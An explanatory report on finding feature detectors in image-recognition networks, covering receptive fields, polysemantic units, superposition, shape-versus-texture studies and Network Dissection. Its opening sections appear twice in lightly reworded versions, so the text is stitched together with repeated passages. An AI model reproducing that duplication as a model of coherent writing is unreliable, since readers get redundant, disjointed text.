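# Searching for and testing feature detectors in vision networks

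## What is a feature detector, and what does it mean to look for one?

A feature detector is a part of a nervous system or artificial neural network that responds when one particular property appears in the input, such as an edge, a curve, or an ear. Physiologists developed the idea for nerve cells, and researchers who study image-recognition networks borrowed it. Much of their work is looking for such detectors in networks that nobody designed to have them.

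Suppose a network has been trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs. No programmer gave it a rule about whiskers. Training adjusted a very large number of weights until the answers were mostly right, and the weights have no labels. A person sorting the same photographs would probably mention whiskers or pointed ears, so we might guess that some part of the network responds to whiskers. Anyone with access to the network can check, because they can read every number it computes. But dogs have whiskers too, so a part that responded to whiskers as such would also respond to many photographs of dogs. If a part never responds to dogs, it is more likely responding to something else about cats.

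### From pixels to ears

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three if the picture is in colour). The first layer computes new numbers from these, the second layer computes more from the first layer's results, and so on up to the layer that gives the answer. Each of these new numbers comes from a neuron. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers in the field long used as a test subject, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and then applies ReLU, which replaces any negative total with zero (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Zoom In*).

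Suppose a neuron takes a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It is specified by nine weights, which are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. A patch of even grey gives 0 because the two sides cancel. A patch that is black on the left and white on the right gives 3. The mirror image gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron therefore responds to vertical edges with the bright side on the right.

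A convolutional network applies the same nine weights at every position in the image. The resulting grid of numbers, called an activation map, shows where such edges lie. The neurons that share one set of weights form a channel. Papers switch between "neuron" and "channel", so this report uses "unit" for either. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for an image or for one position in it. Researchers often reduce a map to a single number by taking its maximum or average. A unit fires when its activation exceeds some threshold, which the researcher has to state.

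The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can affect its activation at one position. For the edge unit above, it is 3 pixels wide. A unit in the next layer that takes in a 3-by-3 window of first-layer results has a receptive field 5 pixels wide, and one layer further on it is 7. Because this growth is slow, networks also shrink the grid from layer to layer. If every layer moves its window two steps at a time, the widths are 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. If a cat's ear is 50 pixels across, no unit in the first four of these layers can take in the whole ear, whatever weights it learns. It can respond to a stretch of outline or a patch of fur. A fifth-layer unit can take in the whole ear, and it can combine the edges, curves and textures that the layers below have already computed from the pixels.

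InceptionV1 fits this description. Olah and colleagues report edge and curve detectors in its early layers and detectors for floppy ears and wheels in later ones, and they trace how the network assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Whiskers are an awkward case because an early unit can respond to them as thin lines, but it will also fire on grass stalks and telephone wires.

The argument from reach is weaker for vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and lets information pass between distant patches from the first layer. The location of a neuron's response is also less reliable in these models. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, warns that a neuron in a later layer may respond to a feature at a position where the original image doesn't contain it.

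A whisker detector could be a direction instead of a single unit. A direction is a weighted combination of the activations of one layer's units, which gives a single number. For example, it might be 0.8 times the activation of one unit, plus 0.5 times that of a second, minus 0.3 times that of a third. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Olah and colleagues define features as directions for this reason, though they find that individual neurons are often more convenient to study.

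### The idea in neuroscience

The choice between one unit and many is older than artificial networks. In 1953 Horace Barlow recorded from cells in the frog's retina whose receptive fields were about the size of a fly at striking distance, and found it hard to avoid concluding that they acted as fly detectors. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published their first recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised cats. They had been using round spots of light, the usual stimulus at the time, and noticed that a bar of light worked better if it had the right tilt for the cell. They later proposed that these edge-selective cells get their preference from the combined input of simpler cells, much as each layer of an artificial network builds on the one before.

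An extreme case of a feature detector would be a cell that responds only to one person. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin told his students a mock case history about brain cells that respond only to one's mother, and the idea entered the textbooks as the "grandmother cell", mostly as something to argue against. The rival view holds that the brain represents a grandmother by a pattern of activity across many cells, none of which is specific to her. Later recordings partly support both views. In 2005 researchers found cells in patients' brains that fired for particular celebrities, including one that fired for pictures of Halle Berry and for her written name. They did not claim that any of these cells was the only one for its celebrity, or that it responded to no one else. Most face cells in monkeys respond, at least weakly, to a variety of faces. In macaques, each face cell's firing rate follows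 a face's position along a single axis in a space of possible faces, which is very nearly a direction in the sense above. About 200 such cells together are enough to specify any face.

### Starting from the concept, starting from the unit

The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to search for feature detectors. A researcher can start with a concept, meaning a property that people can name and label in images, such as whiskers. She collects pictures with and without whiskers and searches the network for a unit or direction whose activation distinguishes them. Often she does this by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a layer's activations. Alternatively, she can start with a unit, collect the images that activate it most strongly, and look for what they have in common.

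The two orders have different weaknesses. A concept-first search finds only features that somebody has thought of and can define well enough to label. A search for concepts such as whiskers and ears would have missed a family of units that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1. These units respond when one side of the receptive field contains coarse patterns and the other side fine ones, which in retrospect is a sensible way to find the boundary of an object against a blurred background.

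Unit-first work has the opposite problem, because people see themes too easily. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which the top images for arbitrarily chosen directions also suggested plausible explanations. In another study they cite, of the language model BERT, annotators read very different meanings into the same direction depending on which collection of text the examples came from. An image collection made up mostly of cat portraits could similarly change the meaning people read into a vision unit.

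The two orders meet when someone names a unit. One unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 fires on photographs of dogs' heads, and Olah and colleagues believe it detects dogs' heads in any pose. That label came from looking at the unit, but it is also a concept, which researchers can use to predict how the unit will respond. The unit should fire for a dog in profile as well as from the front, and stay low for a cat's head in the same position or a dog whose head is behind a sofa. Olah and colleagues suggest testing the first prediction by rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from different angles. The label would have to be narrowed if the unit fired only for front views, and broadened if it also fired for bears. Sharkey and colleagues insist that such descriptions are hypotheses until they pass tests of this sort, and complain that the field has commonly treated them as conclusions.

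### What "this unit detects whiskers" can mean

Someone who says this may be making any of three claims.

1. The unit's activity goes with whiskers. It is high in images that have them and low in images that don't.

2. Whiskers cause the activity. Put them into an image, leaving everything else alone, and the activation rises; take them out and it falls.

3. The network uses the activity. Later layers draw on it, and some of the answers would change without it.

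People run these together constantly, I think mostly because the evidence for the first is so much cheaper than for the others.

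## What is a feature detector, and what does it mean to look for one?

A feature detector is a part of a nervous system or an artificial neural network that responds when one particular property, such as an edge, a curve or an ear, appears in the input. Physiologists developed the idea for nerve cells. Researchers who study image-recognition networks borrowed it, and much of their work involves looking for such detectors in networks that nobody designed to have them.

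Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Training adjusted a very large number of weights until its answers were mostly right. No programmer wrote a rule about whiskers, and the weights have no labels. A person doing the same job would probably mention whiskers or pointed ears, so it is natural to guess that some part of the network responds to whiskers. Anyone with access to the network can check, because every number it computes can be read. Since dogs also have whiskers, a part that responded to whiskers in general would respond to many dogs too. If a part responded to cats but never to dogs, it would more likely be detecting something else about cats.

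### From pixels to ears

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. The first layer computes new numbers from these, the second layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on up to the layer that gives the answer. Each new number comes from a neuron. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers long used as a standard subject of study, a neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and then applies ReLU, which replaces any negative total with zero (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Zoom In*).

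Suppose a neuron takes in a 3 by 3 patch of pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its weights are −1 for the left column, 0 for the middle and +1 for the right. A patch of even grey gives 0 because the two sides cancel. A patch that is black on the left and white on the right gives 3. The mirror image gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Nine numbers are enough to specify this neuron, which responds to vertical edges with the bright side on the right.

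A convolutional network applies the same nine weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of results, called an activation map, that shows where such edges lie. The neurons that share one set of weights form a channel. Researchers use "neuron" and "channel" loosely, so this report uses "unit" for either. A unit's activation is the number it gives for an image, or for one place in it. To get a single number from a map, researchers often take its maximum or average. A unit fires when its activation exceeds some threshold, which the researcher has to state.

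The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can affect its activation at one position. For the edge unit above, it is 3 pixels wide. A unit in the next layer that takes in a 3-by-3 window of first-layer results has a receptive field 5 pixels wide, and one layer further on it is 7. Because this growth is slow, networks also shrink the grid between layers. If every layer moves its window two steps at a time, the receptive fields in the first five layers are 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 pixels wide. If a cat's ear is 50 pixels across, no unit in the first four of these layers can take in the whole ear, whatever its weights, though it can respond to part of the outline or a patch of fur. A fifth-layer unit can take in the whole ear, and it can combine the edges, curves and textures that earlier layers have already detected.

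InceptionV1 matches this description. Olah and colleagues report edge and curve detectors in its early layers and detectors for floppy ears and wheels in later ones, and they trace how the network combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue to detect a dog's head. Whiskers are an awkward case because an early unit that responds to thin lines will fire on whiskers, but also on grass stalks and telephone wires.

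The argument from reach is weaker for vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and lets information pass between distant patches from the first layer on. The position where a neuron responds is also a less reliable guide to where the feature is in the image. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, warns that a neuron in a later layer may respond to a feature at a position where the image does not have it.

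A whisker detector could be a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the activations of one layer's units. For example, it could be 0.8 times the activation of one unit, plus 0.5 times that of another, minus 0.3 times that of a third. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Olah and colleagues define features as directions, though they often find individual neurons more convenient to study.

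### The idea in neuroscience

The choice between one unit and many predates this research. In 1953 Horace Barlow recorded from cells in the frog's retina whose receptive fields were about the size of a fly at striking distance, and found it hard to avoid the conclusion that they acted as fly detectors. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised cats. Round spots of light were the usual stimulus at the time, but they noticed that a bar of light worked better if it was tilted at the right angle for the cell. They later proposed that these edge-selective cells get their preference from how simpler cells converge on them, which is similar to how the layers of an artificial network build on one another.

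Neuroscientists have debated how specific a single cell's response can be. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin told his students a made-up case history about brain cells that respond only to one's mother, and the idea entered textbooks as the "grandmother cell", mostly as something to argue against. The rival view holds that the brain represents a grandmother by a pattern of activity across many cells, none of which is specific to her. Later recordings partly supported both views. In 2005 researchers found cells in patients' brains that fired for particular celebrities, including one that fired for both pictures of Halle Berry and her written name. They did not claim that it was the only cell to do so, or that no other actress could activate it. Most face cells in monkeys respond at least weakly to a variety of faces. In macaques, each face cell's firing rate tracks a face's position along a single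 axis in a space of possible faces, which is very nearly a direction in the sense above. About 200 such cells together are enough to specify any face.

### Starting from the concept, starting from the unit

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from across the field, describes two ways to look for a feature detector. A researcher can start with a concept, meaning a property that people can name and label in images, such as having whiskers. She collects pictures with and without whiskers and searches the network for a unit or direction whose activation tells them apart. Often she trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a layer's activations. Or she can start with a unit, collect the images that activate it most strongly, and look for what they have in common.

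Each order has its own weakness. Concept-first work finds only features that somebody thought of and could define well enough to label. A search for whiskers and ears would have missed a family of units that Olah and colleagues found unexpectedly in InceptionV1. These units respond where one side of the receptive field contains coarse patterns and the other side contains fine ones, which in retrospect is a sensible way to find the boundary of an object against a blurred background.

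In unit-first work, people see a theme too easily. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which arbitrarily chosen directions also yielded plausible explanations from their top examples. They also cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators read dramatically different meanings into the same direction, depending on which collection of text the examples came from. A collection of mostly cat portraits could similarly skew how people interpret a vision unit.

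Naming a unit links the two orders of work, from unit to concept and from concept to unit. One unit in InceptionV1 fires on photographs of dogs' heads, and Olah and colleagues believe it detects dog heads in any pose. That label comes from looking at the unit, but it is also a concept that researchers can use to predict the unit's responses. The unit should fire for a dog in profile as well as from the front, but stay low for a cat's head in the same position or a dog whose head is behind a sofa. Olah and colleagues suggest testing the unit with a three-dimensional model of a dog's head rendered from different angles. The label would need to be narrowed if the unit fired only for front views, or broadened if it also fired for bears. Sharkey and colleagues insist that such descriptions are hypotheses until they pass tests like these, and they criticize the field for commonly treating them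 as conclusions.

### What "this unit detects whiskers" can mean

Someone who says this may be making any of three claims:

1. The unit's activity goes with whiskers. It is high in images that have them and low in images that don't.

2. Whiskers cause the activity. Put them into an image, leaving everything else alone, and the activation rises; take them out and it falls.

3. The network uses the activity. Later layers draw on it, and some of the answers would change without it.

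People easily confuse correlating with a feature and detecting it, perhaps because a correlation is easy to show with a set of labelled photographs. Suppose the set holds 500 cats, nearly all with visible whiskers, and 500 dogs whose whiskers hardly show. A unit that responds to slit pupils, or to the cat's face as a whole, will match the label "whiskers" almost perfectly. A confound is anything that tends to appear with the concept and could explain the response instead, and photographs contain many of them. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

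Showing that whiskers cause the activity requires changing the image. Feature visualisation is an extreme form of this, in which an optimisation procedure alters an image step by step to raise the unit's activation as high as possible. Olah and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link, since everything in the resulting picture is there because it raised the activation. If whiskers appear, then whiskers can drive the unit. Other things might drive it too, so they also look through real photographs, which may reveal a second kind of trigger.

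Whether the network uses a unit is a separate question from what the unit detects. A unit can detect whiskers perfectly without affecting any of the network's answers, because later layers may give it weights near zero. Sharkey and colleagues note that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Conversely, if a researcher switches off a supposed whisker unit (an ablation) and the network starts to call cats dogs, the network was using the unit. The ablation doesn't show whether the unit responds to whiskers, muzzles or whole faces.

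### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues argued that the neuron was not responding to some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because feature visualisation produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A search for a whisker detector could easily find this neuron, but its activation alone would not distinguish a cat from a car.

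The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example with three colours and two units. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), so the directions are 120 degrees apart. The first unit gives the reading for red. Its value is 1 for red and −1/2 for green or blue, and ReLU turns the −1/2 into 0. Green and blue are read the same way, by projecting onto their own directions. So two units carry three colours, and neither unit is dedicated to one colour. The readings go wrong when colours occur together. Red and green add up to (1/2, √3/2), and each then reads 1/2 instead of 1. All three add up to (0, 0), so none can be read. The scheme therefore works only if few of the concepts are present at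 once, which is plausible for most things a photograph might contain, such as whiskers and wheels.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) takes the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues as showing that superposition definitely occurs in some situations. It is less clear whether superposition explains the polysemantic units of a trained image model, because units can respond to several concepts even when the network has enough dimensions to represent each one separately. For example, if whiskers raise two units equally, and ears raise one and lower the other by the same amount, both units respond to both concepts. Yet half the sum of the two activations recovers whiskers and half the difference recovers ears, with no interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about rotated directions in general, and adds that nobody has measured how much superposition and rotation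 each contribute in a trained model. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* overstates its case when it treats a neuron that is active for circles and squares, and for pink and red, as strong evidence of superposition. The activation maps show only that the neuron has several triggers.

Even the cat-and-car neuron is now in dispute, and its critics include Cammarata, who helped make it famous. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and instead blames problems in the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. He now thinks the neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped contour that cats' faces and car fronts share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan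 Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables to the list, and reports no response to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. If he is right, the neuron was never even partly a cat detector, and responded to cats' faces only because of their outline.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, concede part of his objection in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of a language model. They write that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one takes to be a single concept, and that some neurons genuinely are polysemantic.

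## How do researchers decide which features to look for?

Researchers usually start with the network's task. If a network can separate two classes, the images must differ in some way between them, and a person can list possible differences. ImageNet, the labelled photo collection used to train InceptionV1 and many other networks, has about a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 classes. One would therefore expect a network trained on it to have many units for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 does, including separate units for dog heads facing left and right.

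### Other sources of guesses

Wah, Branson and colleagues took the attributes in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* from an online tool for identifying birds. There are 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, most of which describe the colour, pattern or shape of one body part. Belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Online workers labelled these attributes in 11,788 photographs of 200 species and marked the positions of 15 body parts. Someone looking for a striped-belly detector can use the labels to choose photographs and the positions to check that a unit responds at the belly. Researchers have also edited these photographs to change one attribute at a time.

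Wah and colleagues warn that labels for attributes and part positions are more subjective and error-prone than species names. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of its images are also in ImageNet, so researchers may test a network on photographs it was trained on. An older dataset, Animals with Attributes, lists 85 properties for 50 kinds of animal, but the labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so a close-up of a tiger's face is labeled as having a tail.

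*A Taxonomy of Part and Attribute Discovery* points out that vocabularies of parts and attributes come from language, and that the parts of animals often have anatomical names. There is no particular reason to expect a network to divide a cat into the same parts as an anatomist would. Algorithms that learn parts from images using only category labels tend to find visually striking patterns, which may have no name.

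Researchers can guess which simpler features to look for from animal vision and earlier networks. Physiologists had found curve-detecting cells in the visual cortex before anyone looked for curve detectors in networks. Olah and colleagues then found such units in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, so curves are a safe guess for the next one. They are more careful about comparing complex features across networks, because a unit for fur texture in one network and a unit for dogs' bodies in another could have highly correlated activations and still detect different things.

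A model's mistakes can point to a feature that wouldn't be on a list of animal parts. In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that all the wolves were in snow and none of the huskies were. The classifier learned to rely on the background, so it called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The researchers showed ten of its answers, including those two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Only 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each image the classifier had relied on, 25 did.

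Language models can also write the list of features. In 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 which features matter most for recognising each class, which broader categories it belongs to, and what people commonly see around it. For cats, the last question could add sofas and litter trays to the list. They belong there if the aim is to find whatever the network uses, but they are confounds for anyone looking for a detector of a cat's body part. Some AI agents now propose their own hypotheses.

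### Six guesses about cats and dogs

The table turns six guesses into predictions, assuming photographs about 224 pixels wide in which the animal fills much of the frame.

| Candidate | A detector should respond to | It should ignore | Expected scale | Likeliest confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | Thin lines fanning out from a muzzle, on cats and dogs alike | Grass, wires, muzzles with no visible whiskers | Lines 1 or 2 pixels wide in early layers; the whole fan in middle layers | The rest of the cat's face |
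| Ear shape (pointed) | Upright triangular ears from several angles, including a German shepherd's | Floppy ears, roofs, folded paper | About 50 pixels; middle layers | Any pointed outline |
| Muzzle length (long) | A long muzzle, in profile or at an angle | Coat colour, how large the head is in the picture | Most of the head; later layers | Viewing angle, since a long muzzle looks short from the front |
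| Pupil shape (slit) | A narrow vertical pupil | Round pupils, including a cat's in dim light | A few pixels; early or middle layers, and lost in small images | Eye colour, or bright light |
| Fur texture | The same kind of fur on any part of the body, or in a cropped patch | The animal's outline and pose | A small repeating pattern; early or middle layers | Sharp focus, or coat colour |
| Background | A sofa or a lawn, even with no animal on it | Which animal is there | Large areas of the image; later layers | The animal that usually appears there |

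The scales are estimates, and a network's features may not match them. InceptionV1 has a unit in its fifth layer that appears to detect whiskers pointing left, which fits the first row. Several of these features could not on their own separate cats from dogs, because pugs have short muzzles and many dogs have pointed ears, but a network might combine them.

The last column matters most when a unit seems to fit its label. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah considers whether the unit that fires on dogs' heads could instead be a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a fur texture found only on heads. Feature visualisation produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which counts against both alternatives because neither would need that arrangement.

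### Does the network need the feature?

To recognise cats, a network only needs some cue that separates them from the other classes. If fur is enough, the network can do well without an ear detector, even though ears are part of what makes a cat look like a cat.

Networks can classify many ImageNet photographs using only very small patches. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with receptive fields limited to 9 by 9 pixels. These versions had the correct class among their five best guesses for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. A 50-pixel ear cannot fit into such a patch, and these networks also cannot use the arrangement of distant patches.

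In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues reported that ordinary networks rely more on texture than on shape. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues. One showed the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant". Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, while 77.9% of ResNet-50's and 68.8% of those from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) matched the texture. A network can therefore contain units for heads and curves and still classify by texture when shape and texture conflict.

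The features a network learns also depend on its training images. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81% with the same architecture. On these repainted images, the network limited to 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0% accuracy. So to predict what a network will learn, a researcher who has listed the differences between cats and dogs also has to ask which of them were reliable in the training photographs.

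Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the common interpretation of the 2018 results that convolutional networks are texture-biased by nature. They point out that the repainted images had texture all over the background as well as on the object, and that the textures carried colour and pieces of outline. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. More basically, following texture when it conflicts with shape does not show that a network depends on texture in ordinary photographs, where the two cues agree.

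Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, because its pieces are about 37 pixels wide, too small to contain a 50-pixel ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

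| Share of original accuracy kept | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that older convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned ResNet-50 on photographs of cat and dog breeds. Shuffling hurt performance most, and smoothing the texture had little effect. Some ImageNet classes were exceptions. The network relied unusually heavily on texture for the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a dog with a wavy coat, and unusually little on local shape for the zebra.

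The comparison between shape and texture is weaker than the table suggests because the manipulations differed in severity. By the paper's measures, at nearly the same settings, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Those measures use different scales, but the gap makes it hard to conclude from 28% and 80% alone that shape matters more. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that shuffling creates false edges between the pieces. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that modern training made ResNet-50 much less sensitive to shuffling.

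In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found further problems with the repainted images. People often disagreed about which texture an image showed, with agreement of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape correctly in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The ratio of shape to texture answers does not show such failures, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20%.

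Kim and colleagues built a new test with clearer images that show shape or texture separately. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones. However, they had picked ten classes that are easy to recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that are easy to recognise by texture, such as strawberries. The result shows that the network can use both cues, but not which one it uses for a cat, where both are available. Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture cues.

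Researchers still use the older test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) again reports that standard vision models mostly follow texture when cues conflict. *The Shape of Events* (2026) interprets its result more cautiously, as a shift in preference towards shape and not as proof that the model relies less on texture. Someone searching a cat-and-dog network can't assume that it uses fur or that it uses ears, so they have to look for both, along with smaller pieces of shape such as an eye or the tip of an ear.

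### A feature nobody was looking for

Researchers call the coarse-and-fine units mentioned earlier high-low frequency detectors, where "frequency" means how finely a pattern repeats across the image. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of them in one early layer of InceptionV1. Researchers found them while going through the early layers systematically, without any hint from the usual sources.

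The photographs that activated the units most strongly included a hummingbird's fine head feathers against a blurred background, which suggested that the units might detect object edges, but they also fired on the text of a watermark and on brushed metal next to a shiny screen. To test directly whether the units respond to a fine pattern beside a coarse one, the researchers generated images with one on each side, varying the angle and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

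The weights also supported this interpretation. Each unit has positive weights from earlier units that respond to fine patterns on one side, and from earlier units that respond to coarse patterns on the other. In the next layer, eight of the twenty units most strongly connected to these detectors help to detect boundaries. The researchers found similar units about a third of the way through AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, so these detectors are now worth looking for in any new convolutional network.

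These detectors may exist in animals too. Neuroscientists had suggested to Olah and colleagues that they might be found first in networks and later in brains. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) report something close to this in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They trained a network to predict how cells in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images, used it to design images that should activate each cell strongly, and confirmed the predictions in live mice. Many cells had a receptive field with two parts, one responding to a fine texture even when it shifted and the other to a fixed, coarser pattern.

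Ding and colleagues then took the outlines of birds from the Caltech-UCSD dataset and filled bird and background with different stripes. Their model predicted that 99.1% of 1,200 cells would respond most strongly to an image containing a boundary between the two. For 39.2% of the cells, the best boundary was one where only the fineness of the stripes changed. The match with InceptionV1 is inexact because the mouse cells need a particular pattern on the coarse side, but it is much closer than researchers would have expected if they had started from a list of animal parts.

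### Making a guess that can fail

Almost no experiment could disprove the claim that a unit "has something to do with whiskers". A more testable claim could be that a particular unit in the fifth layer of InceptionV1 fires on close-ups of cats and dogs with visible whiskers, whatever the colour of the coat, but not on the same faces with the whiskers painted out, or on grass. "Fires" could mean that the activation exceeds a level reached by only 1% of a separate set of ordinary photographs.

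The researcher has to state the exceptions in advance too. Whiskers on a distant cat may be thinner than a pixel, so she can reasonably exclude distant cats before the test. If she excludes them only after the unit has missed them, she can explain away any other miss in the same way. She also has to set the threshold in advance. Otherwise she can raise it until the only photographs left above it happen to show whiskers.

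Naming the layer, and preferably the unit, before searching makes a chance match less likely. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, according to Olah. Suppose none of them has anything to do with whiskers, and each fires at random on half of all photographs. The chance that a given unit matches the whisker labels on ten photographs is 1 in 1,024, so a search through all 10,000 would turn up about ten perfect matches. If the researcher then tests those ten units on ten new photographs, the chance that any of them matches again is about 1%.

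## How is a single unit matched to a named concept?

It is slow to look through the top images of 10,000 units for one that matches a concept, and two people may describe the same unit differently. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the search. It compares the places where a unit fires with the places where each of about 1,200 concepts appears, and names the unit after the concept that overlaps most.

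### Network Dissection, step by step

The method needs a probe dataset, the set of images on which researchers record activations. Bau and colleagues built theirs, Broden, by merging five existing datasets. Its 1,197 labels cover objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and whole scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's left front leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*).

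The procedure for one unit is as follows.

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.

2. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. This is its threshold.

3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image's labels, filling the gaps between grid points by interpolation, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.

4. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked pixels and the labelled pixels.

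5. Keep the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept.

Each unit gets its own threshold because some units produce much larger numbers than others. As a result, every unit fires over about the same total area, however rare its preferred feature is.

The formula for step 4 is

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

where M is the set of pixels in an image where the unit fires, L is the set of pixels with the label, and the bars count pixels. The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same kind. For "ear", which is a part, only images with some labelled part count.

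Suppose three such images contain the following numbers of pixels.

| Image | Ear | Unit fires | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with pointed ears | 1,200 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Dog with floppy ears | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |
| House with a pointed roof | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,600 | 2,000 | 600 | 4,000 |

The IoU for "ear" is 600/4,000, or 0.15. If the cat covers 12,000 pixels, including 1,000 where the unit fires, the IoU for "cat" is 1,000/13,000, or about 0.08. The unit therefore gets the label "ear", with a score well above the cut-off. Yet it misses the dog's ears completely, and 70% of the area where it fires is not ear. A person looking at the three images might call it a detector of pointed outlines.

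Real units often score in this range. Bau and colleagues show dog detectors from three networks trained to recognise scenes, and the best one in each has an IoU between 0.20 and 0.22.

### How many units get a label?

In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, 39% of units in the last convolutional layer meet the cut-off, according to MIT CSAIL's results page *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. In a middle layer, the share is 26%, according to MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. Both layers have fewer concepts than matched units because several units often share a concept.

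People can describe more units than that. Zhou and colleagues report that human raters accepted a written description for 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They then showed raters the top image patches for these units with either the human description or the automatic label, without saying which it was. In the last layer, 91% of votes approved the human descriptions and 71% the automatic labels. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%. In some disagreements, Network Dissection matched one unit to "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and another to a chequered texture where people saw windows.

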